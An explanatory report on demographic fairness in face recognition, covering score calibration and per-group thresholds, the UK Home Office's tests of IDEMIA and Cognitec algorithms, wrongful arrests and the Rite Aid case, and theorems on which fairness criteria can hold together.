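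All of these tests allow a far higher false match rate (FMR) than real use does. An FMR of one in 1,000 is about 33 times the rate in NIST's one-to-one demographic test, and tens of thousands of times the rate that the National Physical Laboratory's results imply for British live cameras. The comparison also covers only one-to-one verification, so it is weak evidence about how these corrections would affect watchlist searches.

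### Does the best-served group get worse?

A method can narrow a gap between groups by making the best-served group worse off without helping anyone, which critics call levelling down. Brown and Russell checked for this with AUROC, the chance that a random same-person pair scores higher than a random different-person pair.

On RFW with ArcFace R100, AC-Density raised AUROC for all four groups, from 96.3% to 97.5% for Asian faces, the worst-served group, and from 98.8% to 99.2% for Caucasian faces, the best-served. Fair score normalisation lowered it for all four. On BFW, AC-Density raised AUROC for Asian women from 95.4% to 96.2% but lowered it slightly for five of the eight groups, including Caucasian women and Caucasian men, for whom it fell by about 0.2 points each. AC-Linear lowered AUROC for only one group, Caucasian women, by 0.03 points.

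These results are good evidence that the improvements in ranking do not depend on levelling down. But AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it may not reflect performance at the strict threshold an operator uses. Per-group thresholds can change a group's error rates a great deal, but they cannot change its AUROC, because they do not change the order of the pairs within the group.

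In the toy example, suppose each group makes up half of all comparisons and the shared threshold is 4.36. Correcting B's scores and lowering the threshold to 4 keeps the average FMR the same. B's FMR falls from about one in 18,000 to one in 32,000, while A's rises from about one in 150,000 to one in 32,000. The miss rate falls from 0.41% to 0.13% in A and rises from 0.08% to 0.13% in B.

At a passport gate, most people in group A would probably welcome this change. When police compare faces on a street with a watchlist, it would expose innocent people in A to about five times as many false matches. The police could avoid that by leaving the threshold at 4.36 after the correction. This would keep A's error rates the same and lower B's FMR to match A's, but raise B's miss rate to 0.41%.

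### Do these methods sort people by race anyway?

A system without demographic labels can still treat demographic groups differently. The templates contain information about race and sex, so a cluster of similar faces may consist mostly of, say, East Asian women. Salvador and colleagues describe fair score normalisation as essentially per-group thresholds with automatically generated clusters.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) made a broader version of this objection in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* They studied methods that use group labels only in training. If other features reveal a person's group, they argued, such a method still treats groups differently, but indirectly. If the features reveal it only partly, the method can help or harm people for resembling members of a group, whether or not they belong to it. They thought it better to use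 group membership openly.

Clustering can cause much the same errors as a classifier that puts people in the wrong group. A member of group A whose face falls in a cluster made up mostly of B would have more misses, and a member of B in a cluster made up mostly of A would keep most of the extra false matches.

FairCal and Adaptive Calibration differ from the methods that Lipton and colleagues criticised, because they use no demographic labels even in training and do not try to equalise outcomes between groups. They correct the score wherever it is misleading, which may have nothing to do with race. For example, Brown and Russell divided LFW by whether people appeared to wear glasses, and AC-Density raised the worse group's AUROC from 98.5% to 99.3%. On RFW with ArcFace, FairCal also had a higher hit rate than calibration with people's true ethnic labels, at 65.9% to 63.8%. If its clusters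 were only a rough guess at ethnicity, it should have done no better. (With AdaFace, though, the true labels did better, at 74.2% to 71.8%.)

Still, the promise of fairness between groups depends on the templates containing information about group membership. Brown and Russell argue on theoretical grounds that a probability that is correct given the score and the position of the pair will also be correct within any group those inputs identify. This guarantee doesn't hold if the inputs contain no information about a person's ethnicity. A supporter therefore can't claim both that the method reliably corrects racial gaps and that it uses no information related to race.

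The main benefit of leaving out labels is that no official has to assign anyone a race, and people of mixed ancestry get a correction based on their own faces. However, the operator may find it hard to explain why one person needed a higher score than another. The operator would also need demographic labels for a test set to see whether the gaps had narrowed, and could use them to check who is in each cluster.

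### Scores that depend on the gallery

Some commercial one-to-many algorithms already use the gallery to normalise scores. In an illustration by NIST, a search produces raw scores of 9.810, 6.626 and 6.023 for the three closest faces. After normalisation these become 10.000, 5.026 and 4.823. A threshold of 6 would return all three faces before normalisation but only the first afterwards.

This may help explain why some algorithms' false alarm rates stay steady as the gallery grows. In group A of the toy example, the highest of 1,000 different-person scores is typically about 3.2, and the highest of 100,000 is about 4.4. A fixed threshold of 4 will therefore produce many more false alarms in the larger gallery. But the second- and third-highest scores also rise, so an algorithm that measures how far the top score is above the others would be less affected. It would also cancel a shift like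 group B's, which raises all these scores by 0.5.

The correction depends on who is in the gallery, much as T-norm depends on its cohort. If the gallery contains very few people from the probe's group, most rivals will come from other groups and have low scores. One lookalike from the same group could then stand out and produce a false match.

Such a score also depends on who else is in the gallery, not only on the two photographs, which NIST warns makes it harder to interpret. The same pair could score 6.6 in one police force's database and 5.0 in another's, and the score could change when a force adds or deletes other people. A forensic examiner could not convert the score into a likelihood ratio without knowing who else was in the gallery. A force that used such a score in an investigation would have to preserve the gallery as it was on the day of the search so that a defence expert could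 reproduce the result.

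## Replacing the algorithm or declining to use it

Per-group thresholds and score normalisation are meant to correct an algorithm that already treats groups differently. Some critics would prefer that developers train a better algorithm and that operators buy it. Others think most of the harm comes from how people use face recognition, and that police and shops should not use it for some purposes.

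### Training a better algorithm

NIST found that gaps between groups vary enormously across algorithms tested on the same photographs, so the largest gaps are avoidable. IDEMIA Public Security (2025), which sells face recognition to police forces, says that extensive training data is essential for minimising bias.

Greater accuracy does not guarantee smaller gaps, however. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, reports that the best one-to-one algorithm in NIST's March 2025 results had a false match rate (FMR) of about one in 50 for West African women over 65. That was 358 times its rate for East European men aged 35 to 50. The analysis also tracked eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their software. IDEMIA, Toshiba and Rank One Computing had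 narrowed their gaps by region, sex and age, SenseTime's had widened, and the other four had mixed results. A buyer can favour the companies that are improving, but can't assume that a newer version is fairer.

In August 2026, Linghu and colleagues published a training method that targets the lookalikes who cause false matches. The standard method, ArcFace, learns a central point for each person in the training data and pulls that person's photographs towards it. The new method adds a second penalty, which compares photographs directly. For a photograph a, the penalty is the average, over the other photographs p of the same person, of

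−log( e^(s·cos(a, p)) / Σ e^(s·cos(a, x)) )

The sum runs over all photographs x in the training batch of the same person as a, plus the ten most similar photographs of other people from the same demographic group. The penalty is small when a is much closer to the photographs of the same person than to any of the ten lookalikes. Because s is 64, raising a lookalike's cosine by 0.1 multiplies its term in the sum by about 600, so training concentrates on the few pairs that are easiest to confuse.

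The researchers trained a smaller and a larger network on 1.3 million photographs, divided equally between four ethnic groups. They then measured inequality in false matches with the Gini coefficient, where 0 means equal rates:

| Test set and network | Gini, ArcFace | Gini, new method | Hit rate, ArcFace | Hit rate, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW, smaller | 0.64 | 0.58 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
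| RFW, larger | 0.88 | 0.64 | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| BFW, smaller | 0.44 | 0.42 | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| BFW, larger | 0.64 | 0.34 | 78.0% | 79.9% |
| VGGFace2, smaller | 0.79 | 0.77 | 87.0% | 87.2% |
| VGGFace2, larger | 0.87 | 0.80 | 87.9% | 88.0% |

The method narrowed the gap in every test without lowering the hit rate, and it needs ethnic labels only during training. But considerable inequality remained, even though the training data was balanced. With ArcFace, the larger network had higher hit rates than the smaller one, but its false matches were distributed less equally.

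The RFW results are weak evidence. Their Gini values move in steps that fit a total of only about 11 false matches across the four groups. Moving one false match to a different group could account for the whole improvement with the smaller network, and moving two could account for it with the larger one. Score normalisation, which needs no retraining, also did as well as the new method on RFW with the smaller network.

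### The algorithm Britain has bought

The Home Office has chosen an IDEMIA algorithm for a new national service that will search police photographs. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports the National Physical Laboratory's test of the algorithm. The laboratory used the same 401 volunteers and gallery of about 180,000 images as in its test of Cognitec's algorithm, which police currently use.

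IDEMIA's algorithm put the right person first in all 3,513 searches for someone in the gallery. Those correct matches scored between 3981 and 18,922. In the 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery, the highest score was 3051. Any threshold from 3052 to 3981 therefore gave no errors for any group. (The laboratory left out comparisons between a pair of identical twins, who scored as high against each other as two photographs of one person.) Outside that range, differences appeared:

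| Threshold | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, White | FPIR, Black women | Hit rate, Asian | Hit rate, Black | Hit rate, White | Hit rate, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6.3% | 6.6% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2343 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3052 to 3981 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6660 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98.8% | 97.7% | 97.5% | 96.8% |
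| 7727 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.4% | 92.5% | 95.2% | 90.2% |

The comparison with IDEMIA's algorithm is strong evidence for replacing Cognitec's older one. At a threshold that gave an overall false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 2%, IDEMIA's rate was 2.4% for Black subjects and 1.5% for White subjects. At a similar overall rate, Cognitec's rates for the two groups differed by a factor of more than 100. Part of the police's problem was old software. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

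### What "no statistically significant bias" means

Ministers say the new algorithm can run at settings with "no statistically significant bias". A difference between groups is statistically significant if chance would rarely produce one at least as large when the groups' true rates are the same. The laboratory set the cut-off for "rarely" at 5%.

At a threshold of 2010, FPIR was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women. The laboratory's test across all six combinations of ethnicity and sex gave a p-value of 0.068, so the differences among them were not statistically significant. But the test was too small to tell a trivial difference from a serious one. The gap between Black and White women has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 11 points. Choosing the highest and lowest groups after seeing the results also tends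 to exaggerate the gap.

There were no errors between 3052 and 3981, but the true error rates may still be above zero. As in the Cognitec test, the roughly 590 searches for absent Black women came from only 60 people. Judging by the standard error at 2010, those searches gave about as much information as 156 independent ones. Zero errors in 156 searches is compatible with a true FPIR of up to about 2%.

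The scores are more reassuring. FPIR fell about tenfold for every 480 points on IDEMIA's scale. If that trend continues, a threshold of 3500 would give an FPIR of about 0.004% in the test gallery. The police database is roughly 100 times as large, which would raise the rate to about 0.4%, assuming the algorithm compares each face separately. Cognitec's rate at a threshold of 0.8 was much higher, even in the smaller test gallery.

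Poor photographs are a bigger concern. The laboratory's photographs were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and it warns that police may have to adjust the threshold because scores can change with image quality. If correct matches from blurred CCTV images often score below 3052, police will have a reason to lower the threshold into the range where false positives appear, much as they did with Cognitec's algorithm in 2024.

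### Whether police are using it

As of December 2026, the new algorithm is not yet in general police use. In a March answer published on Parallel Parliament, a minister promised operational tests "in the coming months". In November, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said that forces could roll out a new algorithm for searches after an incident, evidently IDEMIA's, from 2027. It described the algorithm as "without bias", a stronger claim than the laboratory's finding, which concerned particular thresholds. Biometric Update reports that the Home Office already uses IDEMIA's algorithm for its own purposes.

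It is also unclear whether police will have to use the fair settings. The chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary this in a letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that evidence from the test will guide the recommended settings, but that the police can consider changing them as a matter of operational policy.

When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition at its default threshold of 80%, the software falsely matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, with people of colour overrepresented. Amazon replied that it recommended a threshold of 99% for police work. Even if Amazon was right about the stricter setting, it would not have helped customers who kept the default.

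### Candidate lists without a threshold

A better algorithm may do little for fairness if police use it without a threshold. A search that returns a fixed number of faces always returns someone, so every group has an FPIR of 100% and there is no threshold to adjust. It makes more sense to ask who appears on the lists by mistake.

The laboratory counted wrong top candidates for IDEMIA's algorithm the same way it had for Cognitec's. With IDEMIA's algorithm, the person wrongly placed first was a Black woman in 19% of searches and a White man in 12%. The figures for Cognitec's were 20% and 13%. The new algorithm is much more accurate, but without a threshold its wrong candidates are almost as unevenly distributed as the old one's.

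An operator can add a threshold to the candidate list. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a minimum score, below which a search returns no one. With IDEMIA's algorithm, a minimum of 3500 would have left every list empty in the laboratory's searches for people who were not in the database.

### Wrongful arrests

By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after a false face match, mostly of Black people. The Federation of American Scientists argues that how investigators use a match can matter more than the algorithm's errors, and its account of the cases supports this:

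- **Christopher Gatlin** spent 17 months in jail for an assault on a security guard. The search image was a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and police later admitted that they had improperly steered the guard towards identifying him.
- **Robert Williams** was arrested for theft on the basis of poor surveillance video. Police showed his photograph to an employee of the store's insurance company, who had not witnessed the crime, and did not check his alibi.
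- **Porcha Woodruff** was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.
- **Trevis Williams** was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the victim's description of the suspect. New York police arrested him after she picked him out of a photo line-up.

A strict threshold might have prevented some of these arrests, since a grainy image may well give a low score even for the closest face. But the analysis does not give the scores or the thresholds, so this is uncertain. Police in these cases also ignored other evidence pointing away from the suspect or failed to look for it, which no threshold would correct.

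The line-up in Trevis Williams's case illustrates a further problem. A search picks out the people in a large database who look most like the suspect, so a witness may well choose one of them even if that person is innocent. This choice then seems to confirm the match, although it largely reflects the same resemblance.

Nine cases are weak evidence of how common such errors are, because many others may never have come to light and the total number of searches is unknown. They also don't show how much of the racial imbalance is due to the algorithm, because police may search for Black suspects more often or have more Black people in their galleries. One recent case involved a white woman from Tennessee, whom police jailed for nearly six months over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

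Police still sometimes treat a candidate match as proof. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes arrests in Florida where officers treated search results as probable cause rather than as leads to investigate. According to POST, a face recognition search was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in Britain in January 2026.

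### Rite Aid

From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Staff in hundreds of stores followed, confronted or searched customers because of an alert, and one of those searched was an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

The Federal Trade Commission found that Rite Aid's face recognition system had higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. It also found that the company had not tested the system's accuracy, enforced standards for image quality, trained staff properly or kept track of false alerts. Without accuracy tests or records of false alerts, Rite Aid had no sound basis for choosing a threshold, whether shared or per-group.

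A stricter threshold would probably have reduced the false alerts. But the company put its cameras mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, so most false alerts would still have been about customers there, even with equal error rates. The case does not show how much of the higher false positive rate came from the algorithm and how much from poor photographs in the gallery.

### Can human review prevent the harm?

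The British government relies on human checks. A trained user and an investigating officer must review every potential match from the Police National Database, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*.

Research cited by the Federation of American Scientists gives reasons to doubt human review. Algorithms tend to fail on faces that people also find hard to tell apart, and people recognise faces of their own race more accurately than others. Some current systems outperform the average person, so a reviewer's judgement can make the combined result less accurate. Trevis Williams was arrested in a city whose rules require a specialist unit to review matches and do not treat a match alone as grounds for arrest. The British inspectors' findings also show that officers do not always follow the rules.

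Human checks may work better with live cameras, because an officer can speak to the person and check their identity. POST reports that in 2024–25 only 10 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts were false, and the true alerts led to 962 arrests. That is about one false alert per 330,000 faces, far fewer than the laboratory's test would suggest for a watchlist of 10,000 at a threshold of 0.6. However, these figures mainly show that the software produced few false alerts, not that officers were good at catching them.

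### Better images and missed offenders

Another reply is to stop police from searching with bad photographs. New York's specialist unit can reject unsuitable images, and a similar rule might have stopped the search that led police to Gatlin. But officers can get around such a rule. When one surveillance image was too poor to produce results, a detective who thought the suspect looked like Woody Harrelson searched with a picture of the actor instead.

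The quality of the photographs in the gallery also matters. Police in Scotland searched the national database with 3,813 images in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a large share of the custody photographs taken between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face recognition. Better custody photographs would probably help police find more offenders without lowering the threshold, so this is the least controversial of the proposed reforms.

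Police also argue that declining to use the technology would leave crimes unsolved. New York police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in the first five years they used it, and police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. These are substantial benefits, but not every arrest leads to a conviction, and the figures do not show how many of these people police would have found without it.

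Results from live cameras vary widely. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. The Home Office says crime in the area fell 10.5% from the previous year, but without a comparison area it is hard to attribute the drop to the cameras. A trial by London's rail police cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition.

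### The objection to surveillance itself

Civil liberties groups have a more basic objection to live cameras. Even if every alert in Croydon had been correct, the police would have scanned about 2,700 people for each arrest. The Federation of American Scientists excludes mass surveillance from its analysis, but notes that people who know they are being watched may be less willing to protest. Better accuracy would not resolve this objection, and could strengthen it by making surveillance more effective.

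Big Brother Watch has urged the Metropolitan Police to stop using live face recognition until Parliament legislates, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Another campaign group, Liberty (2025), criticised the police for continuing to roll out a search system they knew was biased. That record makes it harder to trust the assurance that police will keep a new algorithm at its fair settings. In November 2026 the Home Office promised a law that would let police use live cameras only when they believe wanted people may be in the area. It also promised a watchdog that could seek a court order against a force that breaks the rules.

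San Francisco and Boston have banned police use of face recognition, and Portland has banned private use in public places. Montana and Utah require police to get a warrant. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes a bill that would require federal agencies to get explicit approval from Congress before using biometric surveillance.

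## Which kinds of equality can hold at the same time

An operator that uses face recognition has to choose what should be equal across groups. Earlier sections considered equal false match rates and equal miss rates. Another option is equal precision, the share of alerts that are correct. The operator can't have all three at once unless the system is perfect or the share of scanned people who are on the watchlist is the same in each group.

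During a dispute over COMPAS, software that scores how likely US criminal defendants are to reoffend, researchers proved that some kinds of equality cannot hold at the same time. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was correct about equally often for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that if the labels were equally reliable, a gap in error rates was unavoidable, because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended and 39% of the white ones did.

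### Chouldechova's identity

These percentages are base rates. A group's base rate p is the share of its members the system is meant to find, such as people on a watchlist.

Suppose N people from one group walk past a camera, and pN of them are on the watchlist. The system correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of these, where FNR is the false negative rate. It also wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR of the others, where FPR is the false positive rate. The number of false alerts per correct alert is therefore

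[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − FNR)]

By the definition of precision, this is also (1 − precision) / precision. Setting the two equal and solving for FPR gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and FNR but different base rates, the right-hand side of the equation differs between them, so their FPRs must differ too. For COMPAS, p / (1 − p) was about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. At equal precision, the ratio of FPR to hit rate (1 − FNR) also had to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

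The effect is much larger on a watchlist, where base rates are tiny and can differ by a large factor. Take a camera that catches 90% of listed people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, in both groups. One in 1,000 people in the first group is on the list, and one in 10,000 in the second. If a million people from each group pass the camera, the results are:

| | On the list | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
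|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| Second group | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

An innocent person has the same chance of a false alert in either group. But an officer who responds to an alert will be right nearly half the time in the first group and about one time in 12 in the second.

The police could equalise precision by raising the threshold for the second group. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the toy example, the second group's false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 12,000, and its hit rate would fall from 90% to 73%. An innocent person in the first group would then be 12 times as likely to trigger a false alert as an innocent person in the second, only because more people in the first group are on the list. This seems worse than unequal precision, especially if police put people on the list unevenly.

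### The same conflict in probabilities

A system that reports probabilities instead of making yes-or-no decisions faces a similar limit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** This is the condition that FairCal aims to meet: the stated probabilities are correct within each group.
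- **Balance for the negative class.** People who are in fact negative get the same average probability in each group.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who are in fact positive get the same average probability in each group.

They proved that all three can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The main step of the proof is short. Let x be the average probability given to people who are negative, and y the average given to people who are positive. Calibration makes the average over the whole group equal to its base rate, so

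(1 − p)x + py = p

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Each group's equation is a straight line, and when the base rates differ, the two lines cross only at the point x = 0, y = 1, where prediction is perfect.

In the watchlist example, suppose listed people get an average probability of 60% in both groups. For the probabilities to be calibrated, the average for unlisted people must then be 0.04% in the first group and 0.004% in the second.

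The theorem covers any method of assigning the probabilities, including human judgement and methods that use group membership. Neither per-group thresholds nor the calibration methods described earlier can avoid it. FairCal, for example, will leave some imbalance wherever base rates differ.

Common test sets can hide this conflict. In Balanced Faces in the Wild, every group has the same mix of same-person and different-person pairs, so the base rates are equal. A system could pass all three tests there and still fail at least one on a street where the base rates differ.

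### When the groups' error curves differ

Even when base rates are equal, an operator may be unable to give two groups both the same hit rate and the same false positive rate. Each group has a ROC curve, which plots its hit rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold, and choosing a threshold means choosing a point on that curve. An operator can always find thresholds that equalise either rate alone. Equalising both requires a point that lies on both curves, and the curves may not cross at usable error rates.

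In the original toy example, the two groups' curves coincide, so separate thresholds equalised both rates. In the variant where only group B's different-person scores are higher, the curves differ, so equalising the false match rates left miss rates of 0.13% in A and 0.62% in B. No pair of thresholds equalises both rates in that variant, except by accepting or rejecting everyone.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes a way to give groups equal false positive and false negative rates, a condition it calls equalised odds. The operator gives a group two thresholds, and the system accepts scores above the upper one, rejects scores below the lower one and decides at random in between. Randomising lets the operator move the better-served group below its own ROC curve, to a point that the other group can also reach.

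In the variant of the toy example, the system could use a threshold just under 4 for group A and then reject about one in 200 of that group's matches at random. Both groups would then have a miss rate of 0.62%. Nobody in group B would be better off, and about 490 more of every 100,000 genuine attempts in group A would fail.

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost for a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The lender profits from customers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. They compared each rule with the highest profit the lender could make if it freely chose a threshold for each racial group:

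| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal approval rates among people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

Equalising only one error rate, as in the second row, needs no randomisation and costs far less than equalising both.

The accuracy lost under equalised odds has been defended as an incentive. A system can perform no better for anyone than it does for the worst-served group, so a lender that wants more profit must learn to predict that group better. This argument is weaker for policing, because much of the harm from missed matches falls on victims of crime, who can't improve the algorithm.

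Random decisions are also hard to defend to the person affected, and they seem unacceptable for police stops. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) points out that when the random step uses different probabilities for different groups, people in one group can't get the odds offered to the other. At a passport gate, a traveller rejected at random could try again and would probably get through, which would undo part of the equalisation.

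### One threshold on true risk

Some researchers reject equal error rates as a goal. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, argue that a decision-maker should hold everyone to the same level of risk. Their example is whether to detain defendants before trial. Let p be the probability that a particular defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining someone, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining that defendant has an expected net benefit of

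p − c

The net benefit of detaining a defendant is positive when p is above c, whatever the defendant's race, so the best rule is a single threshold at c for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also proved that if the law required equal false positive rates, the best rule would generally need a different risk threshold for each group. The decision-maker would then have to release some people in one group while detaining less dangerous people in another.

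"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" estimates the trade-off between public safety and equal false positive rates, using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and assuming that judges detain 30% of them. Compared with a single threshold, equal false positive rates would increase violent crime by released defendants by about 7%, and 14% of the people detained would be low-risk. But the single threshold would detain 32% of the black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, compared with 14% of the white ones.

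The argument of Corbett-Davies and colleagues requires true probabilities, so it doesn't support NIST's recommendation of a shared threshold. The same similarity score can mean different chances of a match in two groups, in which case one threshold on the raw score sets two different thresholds on risk. When Brown and Russell used a single calibration curve for everyone with the algorithm FaceNet, it overestimated the chance that an Asian match was correct and underestimated it for a Caucasian match. Someone who accepts the argument should want properly calibrated probabilities, or else per-group thresholds on the raw score.

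A threshold on risk also depends on base rates. If two groups both have group A's scores, but one comparison in 1,000 is a true match in the first group and one in 10,000 in the second, a system that requires a 50% chance of a match should set the threshold at 4.49 for the first group and 4.82 for the second. It accepts weaker facial evidence against people in the first group because more of that group are wanted. As a result, innocent people in the first group are falsely matched about five times as often as those in the second.

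The likelihood-ratio argument for per-group thresholds is different because it requires equally strong evidence from the face itself and ignores base rates. The likelihood ratio seems the better standard for a police stop because it avoids counting other people's records against an innocent passer-by. However, police will make more fruitless stops than they would with a single threshold on risk.

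Calibration is also not enough to make a system fair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In each racial group, 20% of defendants would reoffend, and the official detains anyone with an estimated risk above 30%. The official uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and gives them all 20%. Every risk estimate is calibrated, yet the official detains only black defendants. A buyer should therefore ask how well the system separates matches from non-matches in each group, as well as whether its probabilities are right on average.

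Calibration also doesn't guarantee equal precision. Suppose a calibrated system accepts any match with a probability above 50% of being correct. If half of one group's accepted matches have a probability of 60% and half have 90%, precision for that group is 75%. If all of the other group's accepted matches have a probability of 60%, precision for that group is 60%.

### How much accuracy helps

Perfect prediction is an exception to these theorems, and the best algorithms come close to it on good photographs. At some thresholds, IDEMIA's algorithm made no errors for any group in the British test, so hit rates, false positive rates and precision were all equal. Blurred images would probably cause errors, and the conflict would return.

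The watchlist example shows how close to perfect a system has to be. Keep the hit rate at 90% and reduce the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Precision, 1 in 1,000 listed | Precision, 1 in 10,000 listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 47% |
| 1 in 330,000 | 99.7% | 96.7% |

The last row uses the rate of false alerts that London's Metropolitan Police reported for 2024–25. At that rate, groups can have equal error rates and nearly equal precision. In the middle row, however, a tenfold improvement slightly widens the gap in precision, from 39 to 43 percentage points.

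Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, found a formula for how much unfairness must remain. It applies when a system's probabilities are correct for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

Imbalance is the gap between groups in the average probability given to people with the same true outcome. Miscalibration is the gap between groups in true outcomes among people given the same probability. Both are weighted averages. The last term is one group's share of the people with positive outcomes minus its share of the people with negative outcomes. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". This budget is zero only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows.

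There is also a version of this result for yes-or-no decisions. In the watchlist example the error rates are equal, so the whole budget consists of miscalibration, mostly the gap in precision. Reducing the false positive rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 cuts the budget by about 64% even though the precision gap widens, because the formula gives that gap less weight when there are fewer alerts. A smaller budget is therefore better overall, but it doesn't guarantee that the gap an operator cares about has shrunk.

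In experiments on the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and also raised total unfairness by making predictions less accurate. This is a good reason to improve the algorithm before adjusting its outputs. The formula doesn't determine how to divide the unfairness that remains. A 2025 method by Zehlike and colleagues, which Elzayn and Goldin cite, lets the user decide how much priority to give calibration over balance.

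### Is approximate equality good enough?

The theorems rule out exact equality, but few operators need it. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that are possible when each may differ slightly between two groups. Allowing differences of up to 10 percentage points increased the number of combinations from 3,640 to 199,314. With differences of up to five points, many combinations were possible as long as the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart.

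Solutions were most common when base rates were near 50%. In New York employment data, base rates for racial groups ranged from 42% to 50%, and approximate fairness was possible however many people the system selected. In data on a Ukrainian school test, the base rates were 4% for girls and 11% for boys. This gap was smaller in percentage points, but approximate fairness was impossible at every selection size. Chouldechova's identity explains why, because it depends on the ratio between the groups' values of p / (1 − p). That ratio was 1.4 in the New York data and 2.7 in the Ukrainian data, and it is 10 in the watchlist example.

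As noted earlier, a tolerance in percentage points can also hide a large ratio between small error rates. Suppose both groups on the watchlist have a 90% hit rate and 47% precision, with false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.01%. These rates easily pass Bell and colleagues' test, although innocent people in one group are ten times as likely to trigger a false alert. Their result is reassuring for decisions such as who gets extra tutoring, but much less so for face recognition. An operator that wants approximate equality should limit the ratio between groups' false positive rates and also set a maximum rate for every group.

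The conflict is also mild where nearly everyone is genuine. Suppose impostors make one in 10,000 attempts at a passport gate in one group and one in 100,000 in another. If the gate wrongly rejects 1% of genuine travellers and wrongly accepts 0.1% of impostors, more than 99.9999% of the people it accepts are genuine in both groups. But about 1% of the people it rejects are impostors in the first group, compared with about 0.1% in the second. Officers should therefore treat a rejection as a probable technical failure in both groups.

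### Other theoretical work from 2026

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that passing any finite list of fairness tests can't show that a system is fair in every respect. The proof represents the difference between two groups' data as an arrow in a high-dimensional space. Each test checks whether the arrow extends at all in one direction. If the groups differ but the system passes every test, the arrow must extend in a direction that no test checked. Unlike the earlier theorems, this result holds even when base rates are equal.

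In the British tests of live cameras, a significant imbalance appeared only once the laboratory lowered the threshold, which illustrates the practical problem. Still, the theorem guarantees only that some test would fail, and that test may measure something harmless. An operator needs to pass only the tests that correspond to real harms.

Smola and Smola also considered removing all information about group membership from the data a system uses. If base rates differ and the data contain no group information, both overall and among people with the same outcome, the data can't predict the outcome at all. An operator can remove only part of the information, but the more the base rates differ, the more fairness the operator must give up for the same predictive power.

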